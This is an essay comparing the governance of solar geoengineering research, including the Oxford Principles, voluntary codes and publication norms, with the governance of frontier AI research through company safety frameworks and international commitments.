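# What the governance of solar geoengineering research can teach the governance of frontier AI research

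## Two kinds of research and what it means to govern them

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth. Scientists have proposed it to limit some of the damage from climate change while countries cut emissions, but no one has yet tried it at a scale that would change the climate. Much of the literature calls it solar radiation modification or solar radiation management (SRM). Frontier AI research is the work of building and studying the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time, the kind that write text and software and can carry out long tasks on a computer.

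Solar geoengineering and frontier AI have almost nothing in common technically, but in both fields somebody has to write rules for research before good evidence about the finished technology exists. Either technology could affect everyone, and the research can itself do harm or make later use more likely. Since about 2009, scientists, funders and governments have tried to write such rules for solar geoengineering, using principles, voluntary codes, registries, size limits, staged approval, oversight committees and moratoria. Most of these have a counterpart in AI.

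### Cooling the Earth with particles

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) lists several techniques, from more reflective ground surfaces to mirrors in space. Researchers have focused mostly on two of them.

Stratospheric aerosol injection would spread reflective particles, or gases that form them, in the stratosphere, the dry and stable layer above the weather. The particles would scatter a small share of incoming sunlight back to space. A ton of material cools far more in the stratosphere than in the lower atmosphere because the particles last longer there. Sulphur particles typically stay in the stratosphere for 12 to 18 months, whereas in the lower atmosphere they react with water and fall as acid rain within days to weeks, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026).

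Volcanoes can cool the planet by throwing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, the gas turned into fine droplets that spread around the globe. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences puts the cooling at nearly 1°F, or about half a degree Celsius, over the following year. The effect faded as the droplets fell out of the stratosphere. Pinatubo is good evidence that the basic mechanism works, but much weaker evidence about what decades of steady injection would do, since an eruption is a single pulse. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) says that scientists understand the likely effect on global temperature reasonably well but remain unsure about regional effects on weather, agriculture and ecosystems. Some areas could get relief while others faced new risks, such as a shifted monsoon.

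In marine cloud brightening, ships or shore stations would spray fine sea-salt particles into low clouds over the sea. Water condenses on the salt, so the same amount of cloud water forms more and smaller droplets, which makes the cloud reflect more light. Exhaust particles from ships sometimes do this unintentionally, leaving bright tracks in the clouds behind them.

Because the particles are short-lived, a small experiment leaves almost nothing behind, but a large programme would constantly need new ones. If it stopped suddenly while greenhouse gases remained high, the warming it had masked would return fast. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) calls this termination shock, and lists it alongside the danger that a single country or company might act alone and set off a conflict.

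Solar geoengineering research moves from simulation towards outdoor experiments. Most of it is computer modelling, in which scientists add a chosen amount of aerosol to a climate model and compare the temperature and rainfall with a run that has none. In the laboratory, scientists measure how candidate particles reflect light and react with other chemicals, then use the results to improve the models. Some gaps remain that neither method can close. Roberts mentions a disagreement by a factor of two over basic aerosol physics.

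The next step is a small outdoor experiment, which may only test equipment and release nothing. Any release ranges from one kilogram to one ton of material, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology. These releases are meant to show how particles spread and affect the surrounding air. Harvard researchers, for example, planned to release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon and measure changes in the air's chemistry. Talati notes that this is less than an ordinary plane flight emits.

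POST puts intermediate releases at up to 1,000 tonnes. For full use, Resources for the Future's *The Future of Solar Geoengineering Research* describes specially designed aircraft carrying millions of tons of sulphates. A one-kilogram test is about a billion times smaller than a release of one million tons, and no experiment anywhere near that small can show what the technology would do to the climate. To distinguish a cooling effect from ordinary variation in the weather, a test would have to be large and last for years, and people in the field dispute whether that would still be research.

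### How a company builds a frontier model

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The values start out random, and the model can do nothing until it acquires its abilities in a training run.

The first part of the run is pretraining. Developers split a huge body of text into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, a program measures the error, and every parameter shifts slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This repeats over trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb gives the cost:

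computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to calculate the corrections. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or months of work for many thousands of specialised chips.

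Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, and a person or a program scores each attempt. Training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. Much of a current model's skill at long tasks comes from this stage.

Before a large training run, developers usually train smaller models and extrapolate from them to estimate how well the large model will predict text. This works because prediction error falls fairly smoothly as computation grows. Specific abilities, including dangerous ones, are much harder to forecast this way, so developers have to test the large model itself.

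In this testing, called evaluation, staff and sometimes outside experts give the model exams and practical tasks to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also try to get around its safeguards. A high score proves that the model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since a better prompt or better tools might have drawn the ability out.

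A company's own staff often use a model before the public sees it. This internal deployment can include writing software, running experiments and preparing training material for the next model. The company then releases the model, sometimes to a few chosen customers first. It can still change or withdraw a model it offers as an online service, but it cannot recall parameters it has published for anyone to download.

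AI research differs from the geoengineering sequence in two ways. A climate model only simulates the atmosphere and can never cool it, whereas a training run produces the technology itself. The same model file can be studied, used in the office and sold commercially within a few weeks. AI also has no natural equivalent of the Pinatubo eruption, which let researchers observe large-scale effects without running the experiment themselves.

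The two fields also differ in who does the work. Solar geoengineering research developed in universities, funded by public agencies and philanthropists. Private companies became involved only recently, and POST puts all funding worldwide from 2007 to 2025 at only around $340 million. The largest AI training runs are carried out by a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, which compete and set their own timetables. Few universities could afford a run of that size, so academics, non-profit groups and government institutes mainly study models built by others.

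### Governing research and governing use

Governance includes more than regulation. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025) defines it as the structures and processes that guide behaviour on matters of public interest. These include a city council's permit, a university's guidelines on public engagement, and a United Nations resolution. They also include public funding, because governance can support research as well as restrict it. Research governance is the part that determines which studies people carry out, how, and under whose oversight. In medicine, for example, before a trial on patients can begin, a review board examines the plan and may refuse it.

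Rules on research are separate from rules on use. In *Solar Geoengineering Governance*, the non-profit Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG) says that research governance deals with open data and funding, public engagement and limits on small experiments, while deployment governance deals with international coordination and long-term oversight. DSG thinks a moratorium on deployment may be warranted even while research expands. In April 2026, the Council of the European Union similarly called for a moratorium on deployment that did not extend to research, according to Geoengineering News (2026) in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)*.

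In principle, AI governance has the same division between rules on use, such as a law that forbids employers to let a model reject job applicants, and rules on research, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities before training continues. In practice, internal deployment doesn't fit neatly into either category, and that will matter for nearly every governance tool.

A second distinction is between hard law, which a regulator or a court can enforce by punishing whoever breaks it, and soft law, which relies on consent. The UK's Environmental Permitting Regulations of 2016, which POST lists among the laws relevant to geoengineering research, are hard law. The 2017 code of conduct for responsible geoengineering research is soft law, so a scientist who ignores it may lose standing with colleagues but commits no offence. According to DSG's *Governance and Policy Resources*, hard law can stop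 an actor who wants to go ahead alone but may take years or decades to establish, while soft law can be established quickly but lacks enforcement.

This distinction explains why two seemingly opposed accounts of geoengineering governance are both right. Jinnah and Dove reject the common view that the field is ungoverned and call its governance landscape "quite rich", while Talati writes that no international body is able or willing to govern the research. Jinnah and Dove's timeline has 29 entries from 2006 to 2024, mostly principles, expert reports, resolutions and projects. They classify only one entry, the bills in American states to ban the technology, as legislation. Geoengineering research has had plenty of soft law and very little hard law written for it, so there is a good deal to learn from it about soft law but not much about hard law.

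### Who has compared the two fields

Few people have compared the two fields, some starting from AI and others from geoengineering. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas looked at geoengineering among other technologies that people had held back from, to see which lessons about restraint might apply to AI.

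Work that draws lessons for geoengineering from other technologies is more recent. DSG opened a series of such essays in March 2026 with *When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026), which chose three technologies to learn from: gene editing for the disruption of institutions, carbon dioxide removal for the arrival of a new climate option, and AI for security and restraint. *First Comes the Science* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) compares geoengineering with gene editing. It lists similarities, such as patchy rules under which restraint becomes a competitive disadvantage, and then differences, noting that doctors can aim a gene edit at one patient, whereas particles in the stratosphere affect everyone. *From Taboo to Assumed* (Hassan and Peterson, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison with carbon removal and announces AI as the next subject.

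In June 2026 DSG and The Institutional Architecture Lab held a two-day meeting at American University in Washington for nearly twenty researchers and practitioners from fields including AI, public health, energy and climate intervention. *Readiness Is Not a Destination* (Peterson, 2026) reports a shared view that principles alone cannot govern research, and that oversight works best when it develops alongside the research instead of after a scandal. Participants thought that detecting a release of particles is fairly easy, but expected that attributing a change in the climate to the release might be a decade away. One participant remarked that the field has not settled whether solar geoengineering is "the pandemic or the vaccine". People could say the same of advanced AI, and those who disagree about this will want different things from any rule. The meeting is modest evidence because the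 group was small, the account is one organiser's summary, and the lessons were for geoengineering.

Elsewhere AI mostly appears as a warning. Talati, who founded DSG, describes AI as a technology that developed faster than its rules, and argues that geoengineering still has a narrow window in which to avoid the same course. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* makes the same point about Europe, which it says "learned the hard way with AI" what happens when rules lag behind private investment. AI researchers have thus used geoengineering as an example of restraint, and geoengineering researchers have used AI as an example of its absence, but neither group has worked through the tools of research governance one at a time. Even the more systematic comparisons are with other fields. *Improving risk governance strategies via learning* (Grieger, Wiener and Kuzma, 2024)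 compares aerosol injection with gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through a wild population. Much of any comparison with AI therefore has to come from reasoning about the two fields' own records.

That calls for a stricter test than resemblance. Peterson and Nicholson want analogies to serve as "orientation rather than prediction", and a list of shared features cannot show whether a given tool will work in a new field. It is better to take one tool, identify the condition that made it work or fail in geoengineering, and ask whether frontier AI research meets that condition. If it does, the lesson carries over even if the two fields look different. Otherwise, the tool needs a new design or is no use.

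A case from the neighbouring field of ocean fertilisation illustrates the test. In 2012 an entrepreneur, Russ George, dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off British Columbia, partly to sell the carbon that the resulting plankton would absorb. Hassan and Peterson recount that the parties to the London Protocol then adopted a resolution restricting ocean fertilisation to legitimate scientific research, but they stress that it came too late to save public trust. Governments could act because the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, already covered the place and the kind of act, and its members already met to decide such matters. Frontier AI research does not meet this condition, since no existing treaty gives governments comparable authority over training runs. States that wanted to respond in the same way would have to negotiate a treaty first.

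## General principles set before detailed rules

In September 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called for more research on geoengineering and for a framework to govern it. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee then opened an inquiry into how to regulate it. That December five academics sent the committee a short paper proposing five principles, which soon became known as the Oxford Principles. The committee's report treats the paper as one submission among many, although Jinnah and Dove write that the committee appointed the group.

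The five were Steve Rayner, who worked on science and society at Oxford; Catherine Redgwell, an international lawyer; Julian Savulescu, an ethicist; Nick Pidgeon, a psychologist who studied risk; and Tim Kruger, who was developing a way to make the ocean absorb more carbon dioxide. Rayner and Redgwell had also sat on the Royal Society's working group. They used "geoengineering" to mean both carbon dioxide removal and the reflection of sunlight.

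### The five principles and their reception

The principles below keep their original headings from *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research* (Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues, 2009), each followed by a summary of its explanation.

1. "Geoengineering to be regulated as a public good." Private companies may take part, and governments may even encourage them, but state or international bodies should regulate the techniques in the public interest.
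2. "Public participation in geoengineering decision-making." Wherever possible, researchers should have to notify and consult the people their research affects, and ideally obtain their informed consent first. Storing carbon under one country may need only national or local agreement, while injecting aerosols into the stratosphere would probably need global agreement.
3. "Disclosure of geoengineering research and open publication of results." Researchers should disclose their plans completely and publish all results, including negative ones.
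4. "Independent assessment of impacts." A body independent of the researchers should assess environmental and socio-economic effects, including the risk of becoming locked into one technology or a set of vested interests. Where effects may cross borders, regional or international bodies should be involved.
5. "Governance before deployment." Nobody should take decisions about deployment until robust governance structures exist, built from existing rules and institutions wherever possible.

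In *The Regulation of Geoengineering* (March 2010), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee endorsed all five principles but asked for much more work on them. One witness, John Virgoe, had wondered which public the first principle meant, since some populations might gain from a warmer climate and would not want it cooled. The committee wanted a definition of "public good" and asked whether affected people could veto a test, which impacts an assessor should count, and whether anyone would pay compensation. It raised no such questions about the third and fifth principles, and was especially firm that the duty to disclose results "should be unqualified". It was willing to allow small outdoor tests of solar geoengineering if they followed internationally agreed principles of this kind, had negligible or predictable environmental impact, and had no effects across borders.

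The government was less enthusiastic about the principles. Rayner and his co-authors later wrote that it had endorsed them, but the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Government Response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) only welcomed them as an outline whose details needed "more in-depth discussion". Ministers broadly agreed with the fifth principle as applied to deployment and large field research. They wanted exceptions to openness for commercial rights, security and personal confidentiality.

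The principles were also brought to California in March 2010, when more than 175 people from fifteen countries met at the Asilomar conference centre to discuss how to govern climate engineering research. Leinen (2011), whose Climate Response Fund sponsored the meeting, explains in *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies* that the organisers modelled it on a famous 1975 conference on genetic engineering at the same place. Paul Berg, who led the 1975 conference, returned as honorary chair.

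The scientific organising committee afterwards issued five principles based on the Oxford ones: collective benefit, responsibility and liability, open and cooperative research, repeated independent assessment, and public involvement and consent. The main changes were to add liability, with governments deciding who would pay if a large experiment did damage, and to drop the separate principle about deployment. KQED's *Geoengineering Report* (2010) noted that transparency had been a recurring theme of the meeting and appeared in most of the five principles.

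### Why start with something so general?

Three years later, the original authors and an Oxford colleague, Clare Heyward, gave their reasons in *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward et al., 2013). The paper begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows what form it will finally take, so nobody can write rules that fit it. By the time people know, they have spent the money and built the infrastructure, and it is often too late to change the design without great disruption.

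Geoengineering adds a second difficulty because its techniques have little in common. A machine that takes carbon dioxide out of the air can be switched off, whereas suddenly stopping a large aerosol programme risks termination shock. Different stages of research also need different rules. A legal regime for computer simulations would be what Rayner and colleagues call "regulatory overkill", while voluntary rules for a large field test would be inadequate. So detailed rules written for the whole field in 2009 would have been wrong for most of it.

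Waiting is also risky, because high capital spending, long lead times and inflated claims of performance make a technology harder to redirect. The authors conclude that people should agree early on values, which depend less on technical detail, and leave the rules until later. They compare their principles to legal ones such as due process, which courts must interpret before applying them to a case.

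The last step is to turn values into rules. Before each stage of work, from computer model to field trial, researchers would write a protocol setting out how they would satisfy every principle for that technique. A competent third party would examine it and could withhold approval. A university ethics committee might be enough for modelling, but an experiment that could have effects across a border would need reviewers from every country that might be affected. Funders and regulators could later adopt the protocols and, where necessary, turn them into law.

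Most of this argument is persuasive, and it would apply at least as well to AI, where the techniques change faster. But it shows only that detailed rules should wait, not that anyone will write them later, and this turned out to be its weak point.

### What the critics said

A 2012 editorial in *Nature* complained that the principles did not prescribe any specific action. Rayner and colleagues replied that a principle against medical negligence cannot list every negligent act either, but that most people would worry if it did not exist. They also cited the Belmont Principles of 1979 (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), which are just as abstract and have guided American medical research for decades.

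The Oxford Principles can fairly be compared with negligence law and the Belmont Principles, up to a point. Vague wording does much less harm when someone regularly has to use it to make decisions. Courts decide what counts as negligence case by case, and doctors learn from the rulings. The Belmont Principles were applied by review boards, which American law had required for much publicly funded research since 1974. The Oxford Principles had no similar body to apply them.

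Without the definition of "public good" that the committee requested, the term could be interpreted in different ways. In 2013 Rayner and colleagues offered three readings of the benefit of all, without choosing between them. It could mean that everyone must benefit equally, that nobody may be left worse off, or that some people may be left worse off so long as the gains could in principle compensate them, even if nobody actually paid. Under the third reading, an aerosol programme that weakened a monsoon could pass as a public good even if the farmers it harmed received nothing.

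A second complaint is that the principles call for public participation but were drafted by five academics at British institutions. The five replied that the text was only a draft, meant to start a discussion in which others might reword or replace the principles. That was a reasonable plan, but the 2013 article still printed the 2009 wording. Jinnah and Dove report that governance of the field has developed mostly in a few rich countries. They also report that nearly all later expert assessments repeat the principles, which is good evidence that experts find them agreeable. It is much less clear whether the principles have altered an experiment. Rayner and colleagues cite SPICE, a British project that planned to test a balloon and hose, as proof that staged review is workable, but according to Jinnah and Dove, the reviewers' criteria drew on a separate framework for responsible innovation.

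Everyone involved left the job of turning principles into rules to someone else. The committee wanted the British government to press for regulation through the United Nations, but the government thought it too early for comprehensive rules. Leinen wrote that funders, governments and the public would each "need to determine" whether they could work with the Asilomar version. In 2024 the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, published an ethical framework that builds on both sets of principles, according to the American Institute of Physics. Daniele Visioni, a co-author of the framework, said the field had changed a great deal in the meantime, with many more proposals for outdoor experiments and more private interest.

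Macnaghten and Szerszynski raise a deeper objection in *Living the Global Social Experiment*. They doubt that research on solar geoengineering can be cleanly separated from its deployment, because even full deployment would have uncertain effects and so would still be experimental. The fifth principle depends on that separation. Rayner and colleagues concede that the boundary is "fuzzy" and take this as a reason to have governance ready early.

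### Asilomar again, and principles for AI

The 1975 Asilomar conference is the best evidence that scientists' own principles can become rules. M. J. Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010) describes how leading experimenters agreed in 1974 to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the hazards. The conference recommended ways to contain the new organisms, and by 1976 the US National Institutes of Health had turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

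This worked because of two circumstances, not the quality of the principles. A public funder could make compliance a condition of its grants, and the scientists had stopped their experiments and needed agreed guidelines before restarting. There was no such pressure in 2010, since nobody had halted geoengineering research. The legal scholar Hank Greely, in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, found no sign that the climate meeting expressly called for a halt.

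AI had its own Asilomar conference in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, invited researchers, entrepreneurs and academics to the same conference centre. They produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues. One is that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The institute kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, a procedure that favours uncontroversial statements. Thousands of people later signed the principles.

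Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise both the principles and the process behind them. The principles call for a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers without explaining what would make one healthy, and they assume that industry and government have compatible interests, which may not be true. Blue and Hogan's larger criticism is that the Asilomar model lets the people who build a technology meet first and define its risks, so they also decide which questions count as technical and leave the public to react. Defenders can answer that experts were the first to notice the danger in the 1970s. They can also cite Berg, who credited the 1975 meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with, though Blue and Hogan would object to that narrow focus.

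They also describe a third meeting on genetic engineering, held in 2000 and attended by many of the original organisers. The attendees concluded that the old model no longer suited their field. Opinion had become polarised, assurances about containment had not settled the public's worries about genetically modified food, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Commercial interests matter most for AI. Many of the leading experts in 2017 came from companies with products to sell, and such companies pay for the largest training runs themselves, so a grant-giving agency has little influence over them.

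Blue and Hogan further argue that the institute used the principles to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a leading moral priority. One can reject this claim about motives and still accept their point about process. The institute supplied stronger evidence that the principles had not settled how AI developers would act. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In the letter, it quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI should be planned for with commensurate care, and complained that this was not happening.

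The OECD AI Principles have stronger official backing, because governments formally agreed to them and a permanent organisation tracks what those governments do about them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five apply to those who develop and operate AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five more recommend policies to governments. The accompanying definition of an AI system has influenced law, since the European Union's AI Act uses a very similar one.

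A shared definition is useful, but it does not specify what a developer should do. The OECD recommendation is not legally binding, and it calls for systems to be safe throughout their life without specifying how safe, or who decides. Like the Oxford Principles, it leaves open how to decide whether a particular project should go ahead.

### A training run under the Oxford Principles

Suppose a company plans a training run of several months. It will use the resulting model internally and then sell access to it online. Its engineers expect the model to find software flaws better than any earlier model, though they cannot be sure how much better.

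Independent assessment is the clearest of the principles. It requires someone outside the company to examine the effects. The timing has to be adapted for AI, because a model's abilities can't be measured before it exists. An assessor could review the plan and the security arrangements beforehand, then test versions of the model during the training run and again at the end. The principle doesn't specify what should happen if the results are bad.

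Under "governance before deployment", the company clearly should not sell access to the online service until robust governance is in place. However, the principle does not address the training run, and it is unclear whether it applies to use inside the company. If the staff are already writing software with the model, the company can call that either research or deployment. The principle depends on identifying where research ends, so it is not much help when the two overlap.

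The principle of public participation gives the company only partial guidance. The company can notify people by announcing the run, and it can consult those who live near the data centre about power and water. But a model for finding software flaws might harm almost anyone who depends on a computer. The company cannot obtain informed consent from all these people, and the principle does not settle whether a parliament or a regulator could give it for them. In AI, the research itself raises this problem. In solar geoengineering, aerosol injection raises it too, but a small outdoor test does not, because a few kilograms of material affect few people, if any.

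The company cannot use the "public good" principle to decide whether to go ahead with the run. The principle requires governments to regulate in the public interest, but either decision could be consistent with that. The phrase also fits AI badly. To an economist, a public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish. Global cooling comes close to this, because no country could opt out of it. Access to a commercial model is not a public good, since the company earns its money by excluding those who do not pay. Rayner and colleagues infer from their first principle a presumption against exclusive private control of geoengineering technology. Applied to AI, that presumption would forbid the usual business model whether or not the run was dangerous. The principle could still apply to AI if safety from catastrophic accidents were treated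 as the public good and the model as a private product. That seems a sensible reading, but it is effectively a new principle.

The principle of open publication has the opposite fault, because its requirements are clear but nobody should follow them in full. Taken literally, it would require the company to publish its plans, its training methods, and every result of its tests for dangerous abilities, as well as the trained parameters if those count as a result.

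### When publication does the damage

Publishing can do harm in several ways. A company that releases a model's parameters cannot recall them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and a modest amount of further training can remove much of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A published method for getting around safeguards may work immediately on models already in use. A more efficient training technique does harm more slowly, by letting other developers, including less cautious ones, reach the same abilities at lower cost. Even a test report can be hazardous if it contains successful answers to questions about weapons.

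Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers find faults that a company's staff have missed, and defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it. A company can also withhold a merely embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. Rayner and colleagues had this sort of abuse in mind when they insisted that researchers publish negative results, citing drug companies that had withheld unfavourable trials.

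The authors considered misuse, using the example of two papers on a mutated H5N1 bird flu virus. An American advisory board first recommended removing key details of the methods and results, for fear of bioterrorism or an accidental release, but later supported publishing revised versions that included them. The authors concluded that anyone who wants to restrict publication should bear the burden of proof, and they ruled out exceptions for national security.

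For geoengineering that is probably right. A published paper on aerosol injection removes one obstacle to deployment, but not the largest. A reader would still need suitable aircraft, a huge supply of material and years of flights that other governments could observe. Secrecy looks more dangerous than disclosure. The physicist Jason Blackstock told the Commons committee that closed research would feed mistrust between countries and could set off rival secret programmes, perhaps aimed at improving one region's climate regardless of the effects elsewhere.

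The nearest equivalent in solar geoengineering to a dangerous AI publication would be a design for a much cheaper way of delivering particles, or a finding that one country would gain a great deal from acting alone. Either might tempt a government to deploy, but it would still have to build and run the programme, and its neighbours would have warning from the same publication. Anyone who downloads a published AI model, by contrast, already has the finished technology.

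The burden of proof should therefore depend on what an AI developer might disclose. The Oxford presumption in favour of openness still makes sense for the existence of a training run, the general results of safety tests and safeguard failures that the company has since repaired. For parameters and working methods of attack, caution has the advantage that the developer can reverse it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It published the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear may well have been exaggerated, but acting on it delayed the release by only nine months, and OpenAI could not have undone a mistaken release.

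The fourth Oxford Principle, independent assessment, can partly make up for the limits of the third, open publication, when publishing everything would be unsafe. A company could show its training methods and complete test results to an independent assessor and publish only what is safe to publish. The public would then rely on the assessor's judgement instead of its own, which is tolerable only if the company can neither choose the assessor nor decide what the assessor sees.

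## Voluntary codes and company safety frameworks

The Oxford Principles do not specify whom a researcher should notify before an experiment, how long to wait or who should check the plan. Codes of conduct are meant to fill in those steps. The nearest equivalent in AI is the safety framework, in which a company publishes the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Both are voluntary, but lawyers, ethicists and scientific societies write geoengineering codes for other people to follow, while each AI company writes its own framework.

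### What geoengineering codes ask of researchers

Anna-Maria Hubert, a law professor at the University of Calgary, launched a detailed code in October 2017 after three and a half years of study, according to C2G2's *A code of conduct for geoengineering research*. *Code of Conduct for Responsible Geoengineering Research* (Hubert, 2017) addresses governments, funders, scientists, businesses and private foundations, and concentrates on outdoor experiments.

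Under Hubert's code, a team that wanted to release a kilogram of particles would first assess the possible effects, in as much detail as the potential harm warrants, and someone independent would review the assessment. The team would inform the interested public early, "while options are still open", and people would have time to comment before anyone made a decision. Whoever made the decision would put it in writing, with reasons and any conditions. If the team changed its plan in a way that might do new harm, it would have to repeat the assessment. After the release, it would monitor the site and publish the results, including null results and any environmental damage, with a plain summary in English and the local language.

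Hubert's code is far more usable than a principle, but it has almost no force. In the last article, Hubert writes that "efforts should be made" to promote compliance but gives no one that job. Hubert uses "should" for nearly every duty on researchers and mostly keeps "shall" for what states already owe one another under international law. Like other soft law, the code carries no penalty beyond colleagues' disapproval.

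Four years later, the National Academies' *Solar Geoengineering Research Governance* (2021) concluded that no code for this research had been widely adopted, and that no government or professional society had formally approved one. The chapter is part of *Reflecting Sunlight*, a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The committee recommended a national research programme in collaboration with other countries. According to Jinnah and Dove, the recommended funding was $100–200 million, with a fifth of it for social questions.

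The committee wanted that programme to include a code of conduct, along with a public registry, data sharing, impact assessments, permits and public engagement. American law had left large gaps. Modelling and laboratory studies generally trigger no environmental law, and an experiment without significant federal involvement needs no federal environmental review. The federal law on weather modification requires people to report their activities but not to get a permit. Existing statutes also deal with physical effects, whereas much of the public's concern is social or ethical. The committee thought that treaty talks among nearly 200 countries would probably produce weak agreements at first, so it expected the first useful rules to be domestic.

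The National Academies described several ways to use a code. Researchers can follow one voluntarily, funders can make it a condition of grants, and funders can also bind themselves to it. Ideally, the committee wanted an international body to adopt a code, and it pointed to the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose members personally commit to its guidelines. Geoengineering researchers had no such society to join. Jinnah and Dove's timeline, which runs to 2024, also lists no American research programme of the kind the committee proposed, so there were no programme grants that could require researchers to follow the code.

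The American Geophysical Union (AGU) tried next, publishing an ethical framework in October 2024. It took two years to develop, with an advisory board of more than 40 experts and contributions from hundreds of people, according to AGU's *Ethical framework aims to counter risks of geoengineering research* (2024). Under the framework, researchers should publicly justify their work, consider what would happen if someone scaled it up, disclose all funding, and obtain the free, prior and informed consent of any Indigenous peoples the work is likely to affect. Funders should require approval from an independent body where a technology carries significant risks.

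Hubert wrote mainly about outdoor experiments, but the AGU applied its principles equally to computer modelling and laboratory work. Duncan McLaren, one of the contributors, defends this choice in Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024). A simulation releases nothing into the air, but it can do political harm by giving governments an excuse to cut emissions more slowly. McLaren admits that a framework could have the same effect, since careful rules for geoengineering research may make the technology look like an ordinary part of climate policy.

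The AGU "strongly encourage[s]" researchers, funders and policymakers to embrace the framework. The AGU's *Ethical Framework Principles for Climate Intervention Research* suggests that funders build the principles into their criteria for proposals, but it names no funder that has done so. The AGU also publishes scientific journals, so it could refuse papers from researchers who ignored the principles, but its announcement contains no such condition. McLaren saw Britain as an early test because two public funders were about to pay for geoengineering research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) promised a new ethics committee for its field experiments. The Natural Environment Research Council seemed to be relying mostly on ordinary university procedures, which McLaren thought inadequate.

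Ignoring good practice can still have consequences. Visioni, the framework's co-author, told the reporter Clare Zhang (2024), in *American Geophysical Union Proposes Ethics for Geoengineering*, that local opposition had blocked experiments by Harvard and the University of Washington even though both had met their legal requirements. He thought earlier engagement might have helped, and cited projects by the University of the Arctic and the Australian government that consulted people early and met no such resistance. These few cases cannot prove that consultation made the difference, but they do show that opponents of the American experiments could stop them by denying the researchers a site, without needing a code of conduct.

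### What a company safety framework contains

AI companies' frameworks are more specific about what should trigger action. Their basic unit is what Holden Karnofsky calls an "if-then commitment", which requires certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain capability. People who disagree about whether the danger is near can still agree on the commitment. Sceptics give up little by signing, because they expect that the condition will not be met for a long time.

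*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes what company safety frameworks usually contain. A company first lists the risk areas it will watch. Anthropic's include autonomous AI research and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's include biological and chemical capabilities, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For each area, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that would be dangerous without stronger protection.

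The company then tests its models against those thresholds. Developers use exams, practical tasks and uplift studies, which measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task beyond what they could do with other available tools.

If a model gets close to a threshold, the framework calls for safeguards, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers, limits on who may use it, or better security against theft of its parameters. Some companies also commit to notifying a government. For the most serious cases, a framework may include a promise to withhold the model from the public or halt its development.

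Anthropic applied its own framework in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Its staff could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stronger protection, so they activated that protection as a precaution. This made the model's parameters harder to steal and its safeguards harder to get around. No law required this, so it is fair evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a company does. But Anthropic still launched the model, so the case does not show whether a company would give up a launch, which is a harder test.

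Anthropic published the first company safety framework for frontier AI in September 2023, which it developed with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR published a general proposal for other companies later that month. In May 2024 governments and companies met at an AI summit in Seoul, where twenty companies signed a set of commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and three Chinese developers. Each agreed to assess its models' risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

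According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, never published a framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies signed separate safety commitments in December 2024, but their follow-through was similarly limited. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published results from their risk evaluations.

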